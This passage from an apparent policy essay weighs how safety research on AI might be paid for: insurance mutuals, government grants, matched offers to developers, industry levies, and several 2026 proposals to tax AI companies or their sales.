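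For the proposal to work, the law would also have to stop developers from using captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Otherwise the largest developers would insure themselves and share nothing. The law should also make developers liable whether or not they were careless. If courts ask only whether a company met the usual standards of its industry, a monopoly insurer can save money by keeping those standards low, and may avoid research that would raise them.

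Even a well-designed mutual would fund only some kinds of research. Trout does not expect insurers to pay for entirely new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' current products. The mutual would also have to price risks with almost no record of past losses. Insurers have done this fairly well for nuclear accidents, which they knew could happen, but before September 2001 they did it very badly for terrorism, which they had hardly considered.

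### Grants and industry levies

Grants can pay for work that the other instruments leave out, such as early research whose result nobody can yet describe, or research at a university or nonprofit that has no product to sell. In the example, a government could give a university the full $80m. Finkelstein assumes that each $1 of public spending costs society $1.40, because of the economic cost of raising taxes. The grant would then cost society $112m, and the method would still be worth about 18 times as much.

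The government could spend less by offering the five developers $30m if they put in the other $50m. Together they would gain $10m, and each would have to expect the offer to lapse if it refused to pay its share. Such an offer works only if the government knows roughly what the method is worth to them. If it were worth $90m, they would already have enough reason to pay for it themselves, and the $30m could be wasted.

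An industry levy stops developers from free riding on one another, because the law makes all of them pay. If the five shared the $80m equally, each would pay $16m. The developer that makes the method would gain $4m and each rival would lose $6m, so most of the five would oppose the levy even though society gains almost $2bn. In Wilson's terms, this is entrepreneurial politics, in which a few companies bear the cost and a large public benefits.

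A levy raises money but does not by itself make a company more careful. The US oil spill fund gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout warns that funds like this can weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, because they pay for the damage. A levy that paid only for research would avoid that problem. Charging riskier companies more would reward care, but officials would have to measure the risk, which is as hard for them as for insurers.

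Several proposals in 2026 would tax AI, mostly for purposes other than safety research. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, recommend studying a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. They worry that automation will reduce tax revenue and living standards. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax that would partly pay for help to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax based partly on data centres' energy use, with the proceeds also going to workers.

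Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* goes furthest. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to The Next Web (2026), the tax would apply to companies with more than $200m in annual AI sales, and the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders says this would give every American more than $1,000 a year, with anything left over going to healthcare, education and housing. A public commission could also use the fund's votes to block company decisions it considered harmful, which might affect safety more than a research budget would.

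At $1,000 each, the payments would cost about $340bn a year. One per cent of that would be $3.4bn, nearly twice what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. But a voter will notice a $1,000 payment and is unlikely to notice an accident that research prevented, so politicians have more reason to promise the payment. At least one plan would give safety a share. Blockchain News reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed in April to tax AI use and take public stakes in leading AI companies. Most of the uses he listed for the money were direct payments, retraining and education, but he also included AI safety oversight.
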